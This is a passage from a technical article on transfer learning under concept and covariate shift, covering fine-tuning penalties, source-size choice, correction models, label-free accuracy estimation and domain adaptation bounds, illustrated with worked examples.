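The error floor comes from the part of the target function that no combination of the kept features can produce, and it rose with the share of deleted units. The error of networks trained from scratch fell roughly as n^(−1.18), where n is the number of target cases, so doubling n cut the error by a little over half. Tahir and colleagues predicted the start of negative transfer by finding where this curve crosses the floor, and the prediction became more accurate as n grew. It ignores the error from refitting on a finite sample, which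 matters more when labels are few. The exponent was fitted to observed errors because no theory yet gives the error of such networks on finite data. The test therefore supports the idea of a floor in small networks with normally distributed inputs, but it is weaker evidence about where the crossing would fall for a large model trained on text or images.

In another run, the source lacked 90% of the target teacher's units. A network trained on it in the ordinary way transferred poorly at almost every target sample size. The researchers then added a penalty that held the hidden weights near their random starting values during source training. The best penalty they tried eliminated negative transfer. They chose it by its error on the target task, so a developer would need target labels to do the same.

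### Why the distance between datasets can mislead

Tahir and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the source and target data can be a very poor guide to how well a source model transfers. When only the input-output relation changes and the noise is normal, this divergence is the shift term divided by 2σ². The shift term can be arbitrarily large for two functions built from the same hidden features, yet refitting the output weights turns one into the other.

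For example, suppose σ = 0.2 and the target coefficients are −3 times the source ones. The shift term is 16 and the divergence is 200, but last-layer retraining removes the whole loss. If instead the target coefficients have length 1 and are at right angles to the source ones, the divergence is only 25, but last-layer retraining recovers none of the target variance that the inputs could explain. Tahir and colleagues also state the result for the Dudley metric, which cannot be right as written because that metric never exceeds 2. The argument does work for the Wasserstein distance, which has no upper limit.

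For fine-tuning in the linear model, however, distance is a good guide to how useful the source model is. The fine-tuned network keeps its source coefficients in the unreached directions, so its loss there is proportional to the shift term. For a fixed noise level and length of β_T, a larger divergence always makes the source model a worse starting point. Whether two tasks count as similar therefore depends on which weights the trainer will change.

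### Penalising distance from the source weights

Fine-tuning until the loss stops falling either fits the noise or forgets the source. A gentler method adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights, which I will write as b_S, and minimises

sum of (y − b·x)² over the target cases + λ × (length of b − b_S)²

A very large λ gives the frozen model, and a λ close to zero gives the fine-tuned network described above. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) analyses this method, known as L2-SP, for linear regression with fewer cases than weights in both populations.

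Ordinary ridge regression on the target is the same method with zero in place of b_S. In both, the weights are a compromise between the target data and an anchor. Both treat the target data and their noise identically, so the only difference is how far the anchor lies from β_T. If the inputs are independent and have equal variances, the average excess risks are

with the source anchor: A × mean of (length of b_S − β_T)² + V

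with the zero anchor: A × (length of β_T)² + V

A and V depend on the number of target cases, the target noise and λ, and they are the same in both lines. Transfer helps if the source weights are closer to β_T than zero is, or in other words if the frozen model beats the constant predictor. For source weights that fit N source cases exactly, with d weights and a source noise variance of σ_S², Hedges writes the condition as

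2 β_S·β_T > (length of β_S)² + σ_S² × d/(d − N − 1)

The condition for transfer to help does not involve the target sample. As Hedges puts it, if transfer helps with 10 target samples, it helps with 10,000. The better anchor gives the lower loss at every λ, so this also holds when the trainer tunes the penalty separately for each method. But the benefit gets smaller as target data accumulate, because A shrinks. In the worked case with λ close to zero, the benefit is 0.30 at 0.5 target cases per weight, 0.06 at 0.9 and zero above 1.

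This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' earlier observation that a slightly different source can hurt when target labels are plentiful, and with the regions where transfer hurts under last-layer retraining. The difference is that the target data can correct every weight here, whereas last-layer retraining cannot correct the source's errors in the earlier layers. The result also requires the inputs to have equal variances. If half of the inputs vary much more than the other half, a moderate target sample is enough to estimate the coefficients of the high-variance half first. Transfer then helps only if the source weights are better than zero weights on the low-variance inputs, so whether it helps can change as the target sample grows.

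### A source penalty chosen for transfer

The source weights b_S depend on the penalty used in source training, so a trainer who plans to transfer the model can choose the penalty with that in mind. When the inputs have equal variance, the penalty affects the final risk only through the distance between b_S and β_T. The best penalty is therefore the one that makes the frozen model most accurate on the target, which earlier sections found.

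Hedges proves that the best penalty for transfer almost never equals the best penalty for the source. The two are equal only if κ cos θ, the best factor for rescaling the source weights, is exactly 1. The best penalty for transfer is stronger than the best one for the source when κ cos θ is between 0 and 1, and weaker when it is above 1. In simulations with 500 weights, 250 source cases and 50 target cases, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source at κ cos θ = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at 1.2.

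The mismatch comes from the scale of the weights, so it disappears if the trainer refits only the scale afterwards. In the same linear setting, with many weights, the penalty that suits the source also gives the weights the most useful direction, and refitting corrects their scale. A developer therefore needs to know how others will adapt the model before choosing its penalty.

Hedges also trained neural networks on one group of classes, then fine-tuned them on a small part of the training data for another group. The initial training used eight settings of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0 to 10⁻².

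| Data | Source classes | Target classes | Best weight decay for source accuracy | Best weight decay for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 0, 3, 6, 8, 9 | digits 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻² |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | bird, cat, deer, dog, frog | airplane, automobile, horse, ship, truck | about 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | computing and science | all other topics | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻³ |

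In all three cases, the networks that transferred best had more weight decay than the networks that did best on the source task. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best value for transfer was the largest one in the sweep, so the optimum may be higher. The theory predicts this direction when κ cos θ is between 0 and 1, but that quantity was not measured here, and it has no obvious meaning for tasks with different classes. The inputs also changed along with the labels, and the fine-tuning used no explicit penalty for moving away from the source weights. I take these runs as evidence that the best source model is often not the best starting point, and as weak evidence for the linear explanation of why. The penalty that helped in the ReLU experiment of Tahir and colleagues pulled weights towards their random starting values, while weight decay pulls them towards zero, so the two results do not give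 a single rule for choosing a penalty.

### How much source data to use

*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) studies weights that fit the target data exactly while staying as close as possible to the source weights. These weights are the limit of the penalised method as λ goes to zero, and the paper's condition for transfer to help is the same as Hedges's, in different notation. The paper also gives a formula for the best number of source cases when the source model has more weights than cases and fits its own data exactly.

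In the worked example with 500 weights, 250 target cases and a source noise of 0.2, the formulas give a best source size of about 370 cases. Compared with training from scratch, transfer lowers the excess risk by 0.13 with 250 source cases, 0.16 with 370 and 0.09 with 450. With 480 source cases, transfer raises the risk by 0.22, and even a source with exactly the same relation as the target would raise it.

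The advice to stop at 370 source cases comes from the double-descent spike in the source fit, not from concept shift. In Tahir and colleagues' results for larger source samples, the benefit is 0.28 with 1,000 source cases, close to the 0.30 that unlimited data would give. Penalising the source fit would also remove the spike. The advice therefore holds only for someone who uses an unpenalised source fit and cannot get far more data than weights.

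### Pooling source and target data

Someone who still has the source data can also fit one model to both datasets. With equal input variances and plenty of cases, least squares gives an average of the two sets of coefficients, weighted by each dataset's share of the cases. If a fraction s of the cases comes from the source, the excess risk is s² times the shift term. In the worked case, that is 0.10 for an even mixture and 0.32 when nine in ten cases come from the source. Adding source cases to a fixed target sample therefore moves the model back towards the frozen one, unless the fit gives them less weight.

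When there are fewer cases than weights, a pooled fit can reproduce both datasets exactly, but it must then use one set of weights for different input-output relations. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 25 target cases, three sources of 75 cases each and between 300 and 1,000 weights. The pooled fit did very badly whenever the populations differed, although it could do best when the source and target were identical. Their two-step method beat the target-only fit even when the shift term was 60% of the target's signal. When the input distributions also differed, one of the three sources made the results worse.

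To guard against such sources, they propose five-fold cross-validation on the target cases. They train on four fifths of the cases, score on the rest, and keep only the sources that do not raise the error much. In their simulations, a weighted average of the kept models did better than any single one. They do not prove that the procedure picks the right sources, and with 25 labelled cases each fold contains only five.

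### Adding a correction to a fixed source model

The penalised method also amounts to adding a correction to the source model. If b = b_S + c, the prediction is b_S·x + c·x, and penalising the distance from b_S is the same as penalising the size of c. So the trainer can leave the source model unchanged, calculate its errors on the target cases, and fit c to those errors.

A correction needs fewer labels only if it is simpler than the full relation. In the example where 3x1 + x2 becomes 3x1 − x2, the correction is −2x2. With 14 labelled cases, a correction that uses only x2 leaves an average excess risk of 1/12, or about 0.08, which is less than half the excess risk from fitting both weights from scratch. This assumes we know that x2 is the input whose effect changed. Correcting x1 instead would keep the loss of 4 from x2 and add some noise.

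*SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso* (Chai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) learns the form of the correction from target data. It feeds the frozen source prediction into a small network alongside the ordinary inputs, and trains that network on target cases with a penalty that discards inputs it does not need. The correction can be added to the source prediction, multiply it, or apply only where it is positive. Because the small network receives the original inputs, it can recover a direction that the source model ignored, which last-layer retraining cannot do.

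The error bound has one part for learning the source function from all the data and another for learning the correction from target data alone. Each part falls faster with more data if its function is smoother or combines fewer variables. Suppose the source function combines four variables and has two derivatives, while the correction is an equally smooth function of the source prediction alone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error from n cases then falls as n^(−0.5) for the source function and n^(−0.8) for the correction. With 1,000 target cases, training from scratch gives an error of order 0.03. Adding a million source cases reduces this to order 0.001 for the source function plus 0.004 for the correction. Searching p candidate inputs for the ones that matter adds (log p)/n to the error in either case.

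Chai and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the correction is as complicated as the target function itself, their method only achieves the best rate possible without source data. The guarantees require the source inputs to cover every region where target inputs occur, because a correction of moderate size cannot fix a source model that is very wrong in regions where it had no training data.

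### When the target has different input variables

Sometimes the frozen model cannot even run on the target, because a hospital records other variables or a new sensor measures other wavelengths. Kwon and Ham (2026), in *Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets*, extend the idea of a correction to this case. Let f(Z) be the source model with its old inputs Z, and let X be the new inputs. The target relation then splits exactly:

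average of Y given X = average of f(Z) given X + average of Y − f(Z) given X

Estimating the first part requires no labels, only cases with both the old and new inputs recorded. The method runs the source model on the old inputs and trains a network to predict that model's output from the new inputs. It then fits a second network to the remaining errors on the labelled target cases. Some of the labelled cases are held out and used to decide whether to keep this correction, because with few labels it may add more noise than it removes.

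The shortcut of estimating the old inputs from the new ones and running the source model on the estimates fails for strongly curved models. It fails for the same reason that replacing a feature with its mean can fail, as shown earlier.

The simulations used 400 labelled cases and, in most runs, 6,400 unlabelled pairs. In every setting, the two-step method was at least as accurate as a network trained only on the labelled cases. Its advantage grew when the correction was smaller or smoother and when there were more pairs. The shortcut also used a correction step, but it was never noticeably more accurate than training only on the labelled cases.

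Kwon and Ham also prove a lower bound on the error of any method that uses only the labelled target cases, even one that knows the source model and the distribution of the inputs. Their method has a strictly faster worst-case rate than this bound if there are enough unlabelled pairs, the correction is easier to learn than the part the source model explains, and learning from the labels alone is slow. If the last condition fails, the extra error from deciding whether to keep the correction, which is of order 1/√n, can cancel the gain.

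The test on real data estimated chlorophyll in the ocean from the colour of the water. Two older satellite sensors had models trained on 12,903 and 3,880 labelled measurements. The newer Sentinel-3B sensor records different wavelengths and had only 198 labelled measurements. Because all three sensors were in orbit together for a time, there were also about 60,000 unlabelled pairs of readings from each older sensor and Sentinel-3B. Across 200 random splits of the 198 cases, transferring either old model gave a lower error than training on the Sentinel-3B labels alone, and a weighted average of the two transfers gave the lowest error. The advantage of transfer shrank slightly as the training share rose from 70% to 90% of the labelled cases.

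## What can be guaranteed about the loss on the new population?

The corrections in the previous section all use labelled target cases, but many users of a frozen model have only unlabelled ones, which alone guarantee nothing about the loss. Suppose a model has learned a yes/no rule perfectly on the source. The same rule holds in target A, but every answer is reversed in target B. If the inputs have the same distribution in both targets, the unlabelled data is the same too, even though the model's accuracy is 100% in A and 0% in B. Any estimate of accuracy calculated from the model, the source data and the unlabelled target inputs is therefore the same for both, and is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. It is also impossible to tell from these data which of two models is better, because a second model that always gives the opposite answer would do worse than the first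 in A but better in B.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version. Even someone who knows the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs can calculate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption completely determines the target relation P(Y|X). This is because the relation can be calculated from the accuracies. Suppose that switching the prediction from no to yes on a tenth of the inputs raises the accuracy by 6 points. Then 80% of those inputs must have the true answer yes, because 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06. Anyone who could calculate the accuracy of every classifier could therefore find the best one.

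Two common assumptions determine the input-output relation in the target. Under covariate shift, it equals the source relation, provided that every target input also occurs in the source. Under label shift, it can be calculated from the change in the inputs. But the same data can fit both assumptions. In the earlier cough example, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough, and one person in ten is ill, so 17% of people cough. The rule "ill if coughing" is wrong for 11% of people. Now suppose that 45% of people in the target cough. Under label shift, half of the target population must be ill, and the rule is wrong for 15%. Under covariate shift, a person who coughs still has a 47% chance of being ill, and the rule is wrong for 25%. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two normal distributions and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of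 shift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods nevertheless estimate a classifier's target accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled cases. The simplest averages the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. Another trains two networks on the same source data with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of target cases on which they disagree.

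Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). The user sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. For example, if the model is wrong on 8% of source cases, the user sets the threshold so that 8% of source cases fall below it. If 20% of target cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated target error is 20%.

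The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in some of their tests. They first adjusted the confidences to match accuracy on source data. The ATC column uses the entropy of the class probabilities instead of the top probability.

| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes in the images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
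| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17 (animal photographs), familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 (photographs of objects), new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in all five rows, but it was off by 11 to 18 points when the target contained subtypes that the source lacked. Garg and colleagues also used labelled data from other shifted populations, with familiar subtypes, to fit a correction to another confidence-based method. On new Living-17 subtypes, the correction cut that method's average gap from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had a gap of 10.2 without any target labels.

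These tests mostly change which images or texts occur, or how they look, while a photograph of a given animal keeps its label, so they provide little evidence about concept shift. A pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and therefore the distribution of a model's confidences. ATC's estimate would equal the source error, and two networks' predictions would differ as often as they did on the source.

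Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a small model with a reliable feature and an unreliable one, even when the unreliable feature's correlation with the output changes. In this model the reliable feature completely determines the output, so if both features are recorded, the change is only a covariate shift and the input-output relation stays the same. Even here, ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks in the target population.

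### Source error, input distance and joint error

A guarantee for the frozen model therefore needs a term for the change in the relation, and the known bounds differ mainly in how they express it. Ben-David and colleagues developed the best-known one between 2007 and 2010. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe it together with the many results that followed. For any yes/no model h in a class of models H,

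target error ≤ source error + ½ × input distance + λ*

The input distance is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The joint error λ* is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can reach.

The bound can be proved in a few steps. Let h* be the model that reaches λ*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the input distance, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half that distance. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the input distance, plus the source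 and target errors of h*.

Held-out source cases give an estimate of the source error. The input distance requires only unlabeled inputs from both populations. The analyst looks for the classifier that best tells source inputs from target inputs, where each candidate marks the inputs on which two models from H disagree. The distance is 2 × (1 − the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two populations). If that classifier mislabels 30% of the inputs from each population, the distance is 0.8, which adds half that amount, 0.4, to the bound.

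This estimate needs a lot of data to be useful. Redko and colleagues' formula gives it a sampling margin of about 0.57 for linear classifiers with nine inputs, 10,000 cases from each population and 95% confidence. Half of that margin, about 0.28, is added to the bound on the error rate, even if the two populations have identical inputs.

Nobody can estimate λ* without target labels, because it contains a target error. The source error and the input distance are zero for both targets A and B, but λ* is 0 for A and 1 for B. Assuming that λ* is small because two tasks look alike assumes away the concept shift. The problem is common. Of the 24 entries in a summary of bounds by Redko and colleagues, 16 include a term that cannot be estimated from data.

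λ* can also be large without a concept shift. If every model in H has at least 10% error on each population, λ* is at least 20% even when the input-output relation is unchanged.

### The disagreement between the two relations

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ* with the average disagreement between f_S and f_T:

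target error ≤ source error + input distance + mean of |f_S − f_T|

Here the mean is over source inputs or target inputs, whichever is smaller. The input distance is a variant for models that output any number between 0 and 1. It measures how much the two populations can differ in how often two models' outputs are more than some threshold apart. An earlier bound by Ben-David and colleagues already had the disagreement term, but it measured the input distance over every possible set of inputs, which gives a larger distance that in general can't be estimated reliably from finite samples.

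The disagreement term does not depend on H and is zero under covariate shift. It resembles the shift term in the exact decomposition given earlier, but it uses absolute rather than squared differences and is part of an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself.

Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both populations and the outputs contain no noise. f_S and f_T disagree on 20% of inputs, and the frozen model is wrong on 3% of source cases. The input distance is zero, so the target error is at most 3% + 20% = 23%. (If H contains f_S, λ* is also 20%, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives the same figure.)

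The disagreement between f_S and f_T also sets a minimum error rate on the new population. The two functions differ on 20% of inputs, and on each of those the model must contradict at least one of them. It contradicts f_S on only 3% of inputs, so it contradicts f_T on at least 17%.

The target error is between 17% and 23%, depending on which inputs the model gets wrong in the source. A mistake on an input whose answer has flipped is correct in the target. If all the mistakes are on flipped inputs, the target error is 17%, and if none are, it is 23%. If the mistakes are unrelated to the change, a fifth of them fall on flipped inputs, and the target error is 21.8%. With more source data, the range narrows to exactly 20%.

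This guarantee is tight, but it depends on the 20% figure, which can only come from labels in both populations or from outside knowledge, such as a written rule change.

### Aligned representations can create a concept shift

The source error and the input distance are the two parts an analyst can measure, so many training methods are designed to make both small. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is a well-known example. One part learns a representation, the values in a hidden layer, from which a second network cannot distinguish source cases from target cases. An output layer learns to predict the source labels from the same representation.

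Zhao and colleagues show with a single input x that success on both counts can guarantee failure on the target:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, spread evenly | x from −1 to 0 | x from 1 to 2 |
| Output is yes when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
| Representation z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Range of z, spread evenly | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output is yes when | z > 1/2 | z ≤ 1/2 |

With the original input, a model that predicts yes between −1/2 and 3/2 is right everywhere in both populations, so λ* is zero for models of this form. The two populations also have the same distribution of the representation z, so they are perfectly aligned, but each value of z has opposite answers in the two populations. At each value of z, a classifier that uses z is therefore right in one population and wrong in the other, so its source error and target error always add up to 1. A classifier with a 3% source error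 has a 97% target error, and further training that lowers the source error raises the target error.

The original inputs contained no conflict, because no value of x occurred in both populations. The representation created a conflict by mapping different inputs to the same z, which raised λ* from 0 to 1. A developer who tracked only the source error and the input distance would miss this increase, because both would be near zero.

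Alignment also causes errors whenever the two populations have different label frequencies. Suppose the correct label is yes for 10% of source cases and 50% of target cases. With a perfectly aligned representation, a model predicts yes equally often in both populations. If it predicts yes for 10% of cases, at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong. At any other rate, it makes errors on the source, and the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

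Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers partial alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that ranges from 0 to 1:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between label frequencies − distance between representations)²

The bound holds when the distance between label frequencies is at least as large as the other distance. In the example with 10% and 50%, it gives 7%, far below the 40% from direct counting. In the one-dimensional example it gives zero, because half the cases are yes in both populations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes.

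Some evidence from real images fits this theory. MNIST, USPS and SVHN are three collections of digit images in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between them. Target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The collections also differ in other ways, so the decline may have several causes. (The next section covers a test of aligned representations on satellite images.)

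Tachet des Combes and colleagues also give an assumption that restores a guarantee. They assume that cases of the same class have the same distribution of representations in both populations, which they call generalized label shift. Each class then has the same error rate in both, and

source error + target error ≤ 2 × the error rate of the worst class on the source

In the cough example under label shift, the class with the highest error rate is ill people, 20% of whom do not cough, so the two errors add up to at most 40%. They actually add up to 11% + 15% = 26%. Calculating the bound requires only source labels, but the label shift assumption is about target labels. The assumption holds in target A and fails in target B, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

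### When the inputs of the two populations do not overlap

The disagreement term is not always well defined, because f_S(x) is the average output among source cases with input x and has no meaning where no source case has that input. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the average disagreement can then take arbitrary values.

In the one-dimensional example, Zhao and colleagues calculate a disagreement of 1/2 between the original relations by applying the source rule, "yes above −1/2", to target inputs, and the target rule to source inputs. But "yes between −1/2 and 3/2" fits the source cases equally well and agrees with every target case, so the disagreement could be 0. Extending both rules in the least favourable way gives 1, and no data can determine which value is right.

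(Zhao and colleagues also use this example to argue that their bound is tighter than the one with λ*, which they put at 1 for models that predict no inside an interval and yes outside it. That appears to be a mistake. Such a model with the interval −1 to −1/2 is perfect on the source and wrong on half the target, so λ* is 1/2.)

Chen and Xia compare nearby inputs instead of identical ones, and they find the pairs by optimal transport. This method turns the source input distribution into the target input distribution while keeping the total of mass times distance moved as small as possible. The minimum total is the input shift, and the plan that achieves it pairs each source input with one or more target inputs. The concept shift, which I will call the paired concept shift, is the average distance over these pairs between the output distribution at the source input and the output distribution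 at the target input. If the two populations have the same input distribution, the plan pairs each input with itself, and for noise-free outputs the paired concept shift is again the mean of |f_S − f_T|.

Sometimes several plans have the same minimum average distance. In the one-dimensional example, every target input lies to the right of every source input, so every plan moves the inputs an average of two units. Sliding the source inputs two units to the right pairs each yes with a no, which gives a paired concept shift of 1. Mirroring them pairs yes with yes and no with no, which gives 0. Chen and Xia therefore add a penalty, with strength β, on plans that tie particular inputs closely together. Any β above zero leaves exactly one best plan. In this example, that plan pairs source and target inputs at random, which gives a paired concept shift of 1/2.

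Their general bound is

target error ≤ source error + L_h × L′ × input shift + L × paired concept shift

L_h is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L′ and L are the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction and in the true output, respectively. Both are 1 for absolute error. Moving from a source case to its partner in the target changes the prediction by at most L_h times the distance between the inputs, and it changes the true output by the distance between the outputs. L′ and L limit how much these changes can alter the loss, and averaging over all the pairs gives the bound.

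The bound covers regression, classification with any number of classes, and noisy outputs, but it requires a loss with a limited slope. This excludes squared error unless the outputs have a limited range. The bound of Zhao and colleagues applies only to yes/no tasks with absolute error and no noise.

The bound can be loose even in a simple case like the running example, where 3x1 + x2 becomes 3x1 − x2. Under absolute error, the perfectly trained model has a source error of 0.80, all from noise. The input shift is zero (with β = 0), and the paired concept shift is the mean of |2x2|, or 1.60. The bound is therefore 2.39, while the frozen model's actual error is 1.78.

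The bound becomes much looser when the inputs also move. Suppose the output equals x in both populations, with no noise, and every input is one unit larger in the target. A model that learned the relation perfectly makes no errors in either population. But the optimal transport plans move inputs by one unit on average, so the input shift is 1. If a plan moves every input by exactly one unit, the outputs it pairs differ by 1, so the paired concept shift is also 1. The bound is then 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, although the relation never changed and the true error is zero.

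The input term is larger when the model or the loss is steeper. If a classifier outputs probabilities between 1% and 99%, L′ is 100 under log loss, so even a small input shift can make the bound useless.

### Estimating the bound takes labels from both populations

Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, estimates the bound from samples. It finds the optimal transport plan between the sampled source inputs and the sampled target inputs. To estimate the paired concept shift, it averages the distance between the two outputs in each pair, using the weights in the plan. This requires labelled cases from both populations, so the impossibility argument still applies.

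Estimating the input shift is hard when there are many inputs. Even two samples from the same population look far apart, because few points in a high-dimensional space are close together. This bias falls with the sample size N roughly as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving the bias takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia split each sample in half and measure the distance between the halves, which reflects only sampling. They use these distances to correct the estimated distance between source and target. In their simulations with up to dozens of inputs, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

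Noise in the outputs inflates the estimated concept shift, because two noisy outputs differ even if their averages are equal. Chen and Xia tested this with a true shift of 1 and noise of the same size in both populations. The average estimate was 1.04 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 1.14 at 0.5, 1.49 at 1 and 2.45 at 2. If the relation had not changed, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 would still give an estimate of about 1.13. Chen and Xia prove that the bias is at most the sum of the two populations' noise standard deviations, averaged over the inputs. Overestimating the shift makes the bound looser but still valid, though it can mislead an analyst who reads the estimate as a measure of how much the relation changed.

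An analyst who has labelled target cases can also score the frozen model on them directly. As calculated earlier, 400 such cases give an upper limit on the error rate only 6.1 percentage points above the observed rate, without a transport plan or a limit on the model's steepness. The bound, which needs both, is therefore more useful for suggesting where the loss comes from than for predicting a particular model's loss.

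### Results on enzymes, digits and drawings

Chen and Xia compared their estimated bound with the actual test error on three real tasks, using absolute error and β = 0.2 for all three. They show the comparison in scatter plots but do not report the average gap.

The Novozymes data come from a public competition to predict how much heat an enzyme withstands after a mutation, and cover 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained a three-layer network with 20 input features on the 60 families with the smallest error in a preliminary fit, and used each of the other 120 as a separate target. In a plot of the bound and the error, the trend lay just above the diagonal, where the two are equal, so the bound was fairly tight. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) reports an earlier test with one family as the source and the other 179 as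 targets. Its trend also lay close to the diagonal, but just below it. Even when the trend is close, the error for some families may exceed the bound, because the algorithm estimates the bound from limited samples.

ColoredMNIST contains 70,000 images of digits in two classes. A digit's colour indicates its class in two of the populations, but in the third it mostly indicates the wrong class. Chen and Xia applied the bound to the last layer of a small network, using its 128 hidden values as the inputs. With the third population as the target, the estimated concept shift was between 1.45 and 1.49 for every β they tried from 0.001 to 0.2, and the input shift was about 0.51. If two different classes count as 2 apart, as is usual for this kind of coding, 72% to 74% of the paired images had different labels, compared with 50% for random pairs from balanced classes.

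The bound followed the test error well during training. CORAL and MMD, which align representations, gave lower bounds and lower test errors than ordinary training, so alignment helps in some cases despite the one-dimensional counterexample.

PACS contains 9,991 images of objects as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On this dataset, the inputs to the bound were the 2,048 hidden values of a much larger network. The bound was considerably looser, though it still rose and fell with the test error within each training run. A developer could use it to compare stages of one run, but not to estimate the error.

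In Chen and Xia's simulations, which used a logistic relation and ten inputs, the bound was tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues when the shifts were large. They could compare the two only because they had specified both the source and target relations themselves, since the older bound requires the value of f_S at inputs that never occur in the source.

Chen and Xia attribute the failures on the Novozymes task to a large concept shift between enzyme families. Their estimate supports this only in part, because it also includes measurement noise and differences in output caused by paired mutations having different features, as in the example where every input moved by one unit.

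## How is the loss from a changed relation separated from the loss from changed inputs?

Suppose a bank uses a frozen model to predict which loan applicants will repay. The model is wrong for 12.5% of applicants in the source population and 35% in the target. The table gives invented figures by type of applicant.

| Applicants | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate in source | Error rate in target |
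|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 75% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 25% | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Students | 0% | 50% | unknown | 40% |

The mix of applicants and the error rate among the self-employed both changed. The 22.5-point increase combines the effects of these two changes, which need different repairs.

The two losses cannot be separated here. Changing the mix first and the relation second would require the error rate that students would have had under the source relation, and the source contains no students. If that rate had been 10%, the new mix alone would have left the overall error at 12.5%, and the changed relation would account for all 22.5 points of the increase. If it had been 40%, the new mix would account for 15 points and the changed relation for 7.5. No data can determine that rate, because the two relations can be compared only at inputs that occur in both populations.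 The disagreement between f_S and f_T was arbitrary where the populations do not overlap for the same reason.

### The three-term sum

The method of Cai and colleagues, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), therefore compares the relations on a shared input distribution. Write p(x) for how often input x occurs in the source and q(x) for how often it occurs in the target. The shared distribution gives x a frequency proportional to

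p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The formula's value is large where x is common in both populations and zero where either one lacks it. In the bank example, it is 0.1875 for salaried applicants, 0.125 for the self-employed and 0 for students. Dividing each value by their total gives a shared mix of 60% salaried and 40% self-employed.

Let R_S(x) be the frozen model's average loss on source cases with input x, and R_T(x) its average loss on target cases with that input. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

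- harder familiar inputs: mean of R_S over shared inputs − mean of R_S over source inputs
- changed relation: mean of (R_T − R_S) over shared inputs
- unfamiliar inputs: mean of R_T over target inputs − mean of R_T over shared inputs

The sum is exact because the means over shared inputs cancel.

| Applicants and error rates used | Overall error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix, source error rates | 12.5% | |
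| Shared mix, source error rates | 14% | +1.5 (harder familiar inputs) |
| Shared mix, target error rates | 26% | +12 (changed relation) |
| Target mix, target error rates | 35% | +9 (unfamiliar inputs) |

Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each term. If familiar inputs have become harder on average, retraining on source cases weighted to resemble the target may be enough. If the relation term is large, the developer needs new target labels, or an extra input that makes the relation the same in the source and the target. If unfamiliar inputs cause the loss, the developer needs labelled examples of them. The boundary between the two input terms is partly arbitrary, and Cai and colleagues advise treating them as similar in practice.

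The relation term covers only the overlap, so if students' repayment also follows a new relation, the resulting loss is counted in the 9 points for unfamiliar inputs.

The same sum works for quantities other than a loss. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer panels simulated by language models, replaces R with people's average response. The middle term is then the difference in response between people with the same recorded characteristics.

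### Estimating the terms with a classifier

Real data rarely fall into three groups, and with dozens of inputs hardly any two cases match exactly. DISDE avoids estimating p and q by training a second model, the domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs. Inputs that it cannot place confidently are the common ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Average the frozen model's losses on labelled source cases that it was not trained on, and on labelled target cases.
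2. Pool the inputs from both samples and train the domain classifier to output π(x), the probability that a case with input x came from the target.
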